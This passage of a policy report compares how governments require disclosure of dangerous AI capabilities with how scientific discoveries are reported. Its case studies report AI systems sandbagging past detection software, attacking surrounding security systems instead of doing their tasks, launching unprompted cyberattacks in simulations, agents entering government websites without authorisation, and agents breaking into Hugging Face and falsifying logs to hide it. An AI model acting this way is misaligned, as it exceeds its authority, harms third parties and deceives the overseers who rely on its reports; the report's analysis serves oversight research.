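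Since then, federal testing before release has depended on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the testing. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets officials examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Journal reported that the order described participation as voluntary.

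Companies may find such requests hard to refuse. Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of partners the administration had approved. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes OpenAI's objection that this should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes how Anthropic had already withdrawn access to two models over a Commerce Department directive. The government can therefore influence a release even when no law requires a report. But outsiders can't tell what standard it applies, because the White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews.

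On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### China and the United Kingdom

Under rules from 2023, China requires a company to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The assessment mainly covers forbidden or harmful content, such as political material and discrimination. A model's ability to attack computers does not by itself trigger the filing, and the rules exempt services that the public can't use.

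The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models with the developers' cooperation but has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to break into a simulated company network, which took 32 steps. The model completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute noted that the simulation had no active defenders.

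Few other countries have gone further. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

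The table sets out the main arrangements in the order in which reports fall due.

| Arrangement | Trigger | When | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | 10²⁵ operations, reached or expected | Within 2 weeks, possibly before training ends | European Commission | Classify the model; demand information |
| California internal-use summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Normally every 3 months, released or not | Office of Emergency Services | Read it in confidence |
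| US federal testing (voluntary) | Agreement with the developer | Up to 30 days before release | Federal officials | Test; ask for limits |
| UK testing (voluntary) | Agreement with the developer | Often before release | AI Security Institute | Test; advise; publish |
| China's filing | Public service that could influence opinion | Before release | Internet regulator | Refuse the filing |
| EU model report | Release of a systemic-risk model, under the code | By release, or 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Demand more; restrict the model |
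| California published report | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Before or at release | The public | Read it; the attorney general may sue |
| EU incident report | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days for a first report, under the code | AI Office | Investigate; order changes |
| California incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | Review it; pass it to other US authorities |

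### Capability thresholds

The discovery that a model can do something dangerous is a trigger in developers' own safety policies, but not in the table. These policies describe in advance levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company will need if a model reaches them. The company tests each new model, asks experts to interpret the results, and decides whether the model has reached a threshold.

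OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to count as Critical. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, all without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

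This is a less vague version of a consequence test. An evaluator can check whether the model broke into a particular system, but still has to decide how many systems are "many" and which count as well protected. Companies can act before they are sure by treating a threshold as relevant once they can't rule out that the model has reached it. A false alarm causes some delay, which could be far less harmful than missing a real danger.

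A company writes its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and judges the results, so it has the same conflict of interest as a scientist who wants to publish. California's law reduces the problem by requiring large developers to publish their thresholds, justify important changes within 30 days and comply with their own frameworks. But the state does not set the thresholds, so a company that chooses weak ones has less to comply with.

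### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out this level, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

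On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to restrict access to the most advanced cyber abilities and thought its safeguards were sufficient for release. By 2 September, the Trump administration had also reviewed the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the review was voluntary but "we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

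OpenAI published its main pre-release report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September, the day it released Astra. Outside evaluators included the UK institute, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Irregular's hardest set of tests had 226 challenges using real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

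In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular still concluded that hostile use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. But an authority that had seen only Irregular's tests might well have placed Astra below Critical, since that threshold requires success against well-protected systems.

The table shows which of the known disclosures the law required.

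| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 August | White House told of the delay | No |
| 7 August | Public warning that Astra might be Critical | No |
| 1 September | Public confirmation that Astra is Critical | No |
| By 2 September | Federal review of the model | No |
| 3 September | System card with summaries of risk assessments | Yes, in California, by the time of release |

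OpenAI gave the public nearly four weeks' notice, though California required none. It probably also owed confidential reports. Leading models almost certainly exceed the EU's threshold, so OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission if it planned to offer Astra in the EU. It owed California summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI sent these reports on time or what they contained.

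The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and OpenAI disagree about whether the published report met California's requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI broke its promise to publish certain risk assessments, including for loss of control. In May, OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Forlini's, the group could find no such levels for Astra or for two releases of GPT-5.6. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and the newer document explains how that approach fits the rules.

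The Midas Project's argument is serious because the law penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But only the attorney general can bring a case, and a court would first have to decide what the May document committed OpenAI to publish. The system card discusses at length whether Astra stays within its instructions, so the main omission is the promised ratings.

A pre-release report is also only as reliable as its tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose, Astra could do so without being caught by detection software. Its written reasoning also revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings came mostly from telling the model to evade detection, so they do not prove that Astra hid abilities in ordinary tests. But if a future model did, its developer could report in good faith that the model was below a threshold it had crossed.

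Outside testers can also get more worrying results than the company does. In one OpenAI test, which gave models a chance to attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that on 28 September, 25 days after the release, the UK institute published a study in which Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two earlier models. Both results may be correct because the tests differed, but customers who relied on OpenAI's test would have expected the opposite of what the institute found.

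OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Because OpenAI did not release the model, California's duty to publish a report does not apply. The state might still learn of the problem from a confidential summary if OpenAI assessed the problem as a catastrophic risk from internal use.

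### A late notice to Australia

OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia about an incident that had already happened. Its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had accessed Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare health statistics, without authorisation. OpenAI apologised on 28 September for its response. It had planned to give the affected agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, but admitted that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner".

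The laws described here probably would not have made OpenAI report earlier. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the incident would count under California's law only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to California, whose law lets officials pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government but does not mention foreign governments. The Australian agencies could have checked their own systems sooner if OpenAI had sent a short warning when it first learned of the access and the details later. The health regulations already work this way, requiring governments to notify WHO of an outbreak before they know everything about the disease.

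## How reporting AI capabilities compares with reporting discoveries

If OpenAI learns something alarming about a model it has already reported on, it can test the model again, limit who uses it or switch it off. A virologist can do nothing comparable once other people understand her method. Reporting is also easier to start for AI, because only a few companies can build the most advanced models.

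| Point of comparison | AI model | Scientific discovery | What weakens the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody has to control | A large file on the developer's computers | An idea that fits in a paper or in somebody's memory | Theft or publication of the file |
| Who has it first | One of a few companies | Any of several million researchers | Falling training costs |
| How people judge the danger | Tests that others can repeat | Mostly argument | Tests that miss abilities |
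| Natural date for a report | Release | None before the researcher submits a paper | Use inside the company before release |

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet can block dangerous requests and watch for misuse, so an authority that reads the report a week after release can still ask for changes. But some companies publish their weights so that anyone can run and adapt the model, and a thief could copy weights that other companies keep private. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A report on a model with open weights, like a report of a discovery, therefore has to arrive before publication to be of much use.

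Because there are few AI developers, a regulator can ask all of them the same questions and notice who hasn't answered. It couldn't do this with every researcher who might one day find something dangerous. This advantage may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and many more companies could afford to train it.

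### What a test can miss

Two evaluators can give the same model the same task and compare the results, whereas the experts who rated student biology projects could only compare opinions. But a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 1 per cent of independent attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Users may also give the model better tools or instructions than the evaluator did, so its abilities can grow after the report without further training.

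Evaluators can agree that a model broke into a simulated network and still disagree about whether it could break into a real one. Even so, testing a model leaves less to dispute than judging the virologist's result from a description does.

### When release comes too late

A release date is a convenient deadline because the company chooses it and everyone can see it, but a model can do harm before then. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A report due at release would have come too late to warn Hugging Face. California's periodic summaries of risks from internal use could also come too late.

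### When the danger is an idea

The comparison no longer holds when a training method is itself the dangerous finding. Suppose an engineer works out how to train a model with Astra's cyber abilities using a tenth of the usual computing. She could explain the method to a colleague in an afternoon, and people would still know it even if her company deleted every model it owns. The method could also reduce the computing needed for a model from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold. The AI laws now in force require reports about models and incidents, but none clearly requires her to report the method.

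The distinction between AI capabilities and discoveries also does not hold when a model makes the discovery. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the results. One paper described new ways for a quantum computer to attack two official encryption standards, though the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of lattice methods.

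According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. Word leaked, and rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older method that protects much of the internet.

Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer methods faster. An official said this warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's and would not name the companies involved (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Eight technology companies, including Cloudflare, publicly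 backed the warning. Cloudflare's head wrote that his company had been briefed but "we can't give you all the details yet" (La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

The companies were in much the same position as the virologist. Restricting the model would not repair the encryption, because anyone who learned the result could use it without the model. They had one advantage over her, because organisations could start installing existing replacement methods without knowing what the weakness was. Secrecy therefore probably delayed the defence very little, whereas vaccine makers would need to know how her virus evades their vaccines.

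The NSA responded by urging people to protect themselves, which is evidence that a government can use such a report for defence. That response is weak evidence about what else the agency did, because the NSA also breaks foreign codes. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. American spies could use the companies' information to do the same, and outsiders could not tell.

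### A national clearing house

In June 2024, AI policy researchers proposed a US system for handling reports of dangerous AI abilities, modelled loosely on how people report software flaws. It gives each participant one of three roles. Finders are the developers, outside testers and independent researchers who discover these abilities. They tell a coordinator, a government office that sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. Defenders, mainly agencies responsible for a particular danger, then decide what to do.

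For example, a company might find that an unreleased model can discover flaws in the software that runs power stations. It would tell the coordinator, which would alert the agencies that protect the electricity supply. The agencies could work with the company to find and repair the flaws, perhaps using the same model, before the public heard what the model could do. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible.

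The designers wanted Congress to choose the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. They wanted either Congress or the president to name a lead agency for each kind of danger, and they wanted developers to have a clear procedure for receiving reports from independent researchers. Many of the experts they interviewed complained that existing definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties might send the coordinator far too much, while others might stay silent because they were unsure whether the law would protect them.

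Parts of this system now exist. Federal officials test models under voluntary agreements, and California has an office that receives incident reports. The encryption disclosures followed much of the proposed route, from the companies that made the discoveries, through the government, to the people who run vulnerable networks. The designers also hoped to strengthen a federal reporting duty, but that duty ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI.

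The case for making capability reports compulsory is that when they are voluntary, the government can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has found nothing dangerous. Some companies disclosed their encryption findings, for example, but another may have found something similar and said nothing. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't solve this. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that had signed it agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may find a danger the company missed, but the announced steps do not include telling the government about it.

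### A treaty on computing and research

The most ambitious proposal goes well beyond reporting and aims to stop anyone building AI that is much more intelligent than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, drafted it as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think such an AI could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe.

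The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would train under its supervision. Smaller projects would need neither approval nor supervision. The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and less than the computation used to train several models already in use.

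The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking specialised AI chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, intelligence, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, 16 hidden chips could break the rules on approval by passing the lower limit in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper limit and train a forbidden model. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would pass the lower limit in 42 minutes and the upper one in three days.

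The draft also restricts research, which brings it much closer to a duty to report discoveries. It would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Research on how to train large models on ordinary computers would fall into the second group, because inspectors who watch only AI chips would miss such training. The consultants of 1946 similarly worried that inspectors would miss a secret factory if they did not know the principle on which it worked.

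These research rules are the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can track chips because they are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of power. To monitor research, inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources, which are also the best available in biology. The definition is also hard to apply, like other tests based on consequences. A method that makes training cheaper for a hospital might also advance the work on superintelligence, and honest experts could disagree about whether it does.

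Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that verifying compliance could leak secrets. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

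### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China have started with something much smaller. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. He kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI. China confirmed the channel the next day but kept the term AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

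Neither the United States nor China explained what counted as an incident, how the hotline would work or which agency would use it, according to the VietNamNet news report *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. The agreement therefore left open what would trigger a warning, how soon it would be due and which office would receive it.

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had entered Chinese government websites as they entered Australian ones, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

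Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, an official who answered the telephone might not know that an incident had happened. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to the work.

On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for better communication about the security risks of AI, without mentioning the channel. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but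 offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this.

By early December there was no public sign that the channel had begun to operate. Even if it were working, it would cover AI incidents rather than the capabilities of AI models, so neither country would have to warn the other that a new model could break widely used encryption.

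### Objections to sharing reports

Companies fear that a report will reveal their trade secrets. This fear is easier to address for AI than for most discoveries, because a developer can report that its model broke into a test network without explaining how it trained the model. The virologist, by contrast, can hardly describe what her virus does without pointing to the weakness in the vaccine. Inspections like those in the draft treaty could still expose an AI developer's secrets, because foreign inspectors would have physical access to the chips.

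Governments worry more about military advantage. After the September summit, Trump said he did not want to share AI progress with China because the United States was so far ahead. A government can warn others about an incident and still protect its lead, because a warning reveals much less than a model or a training method. But a report on a new capability reveals part of that lead. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations will allow.

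International bodies can also be too slow. A committee that meets once a year, like the one for smallpox research, could miss several generations of AI models between meetings. Permanent staff could read a short first notice within a day and ask for details later, but they could not give a careful judgement that quickly. Fast reporting therefore works better for warnings than for permission to release a model.

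The hardest objection to answer is that a report may prompt a rival country to spend more on getting a new ability, because the country then knows it is possible. This matters little for released models, because companies advertise what those models can do, but it matters a good deal for a secret internal model. The coordinator could describe the defence people need and leave out the ability, as the NSA did when it recommended new encryption without describing the weakness. Even so, foreign codebreakers learned from the NSA's warning that there was something to look for.

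### What each field could borrow

Biologists could adopt independent testing from the AI field. The danger of a discovery often depends on a few facts that a second laboratory could check, such as whether existing treatments work. Scientists eventually checked this for the suspected new botulinum toxin. The tests would need a secure laboratory, and treaties would prohibit some of them. Universities could also follow California's rules by giving junior researchers an anonymous way to raise concerns. Laboratories in high-risk fields could send a confidential summary every few months, even when they have published nothing.

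AI developers could adopt the rule in the July 2026 US policy on biology that makes a scientist stop and report an unexpected dangerous result within 24 hours. The AI laws set such short deadlines only for incidents. If it applied to AI abilities, the rule would cover models that a company uses internally and discoveries that those models make. It would work best with clear thresholds, since otherwise the company would decide whether it had to report. The US and China could also accept warnings from outside researchers through their channel and ask each other to verify them, as WHO does with rumours of disease. When a model finds something dangerous, its developer could leave the details with an independent organisation, as the researchers who tested DNA screening did.

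Some methods of oversight can't be transferred between AI and biology. Biology has no equivalent of the AI chip, so inspectors can't estimate how much dangerous research a country is doing by counting its equipment. Regulators also can't keep a complete list of the people who might make a dangerous discovery. WHO's control over smallpox research would be just as hard to apply to AI, because it depends on keeping the virus in two laboratories, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.
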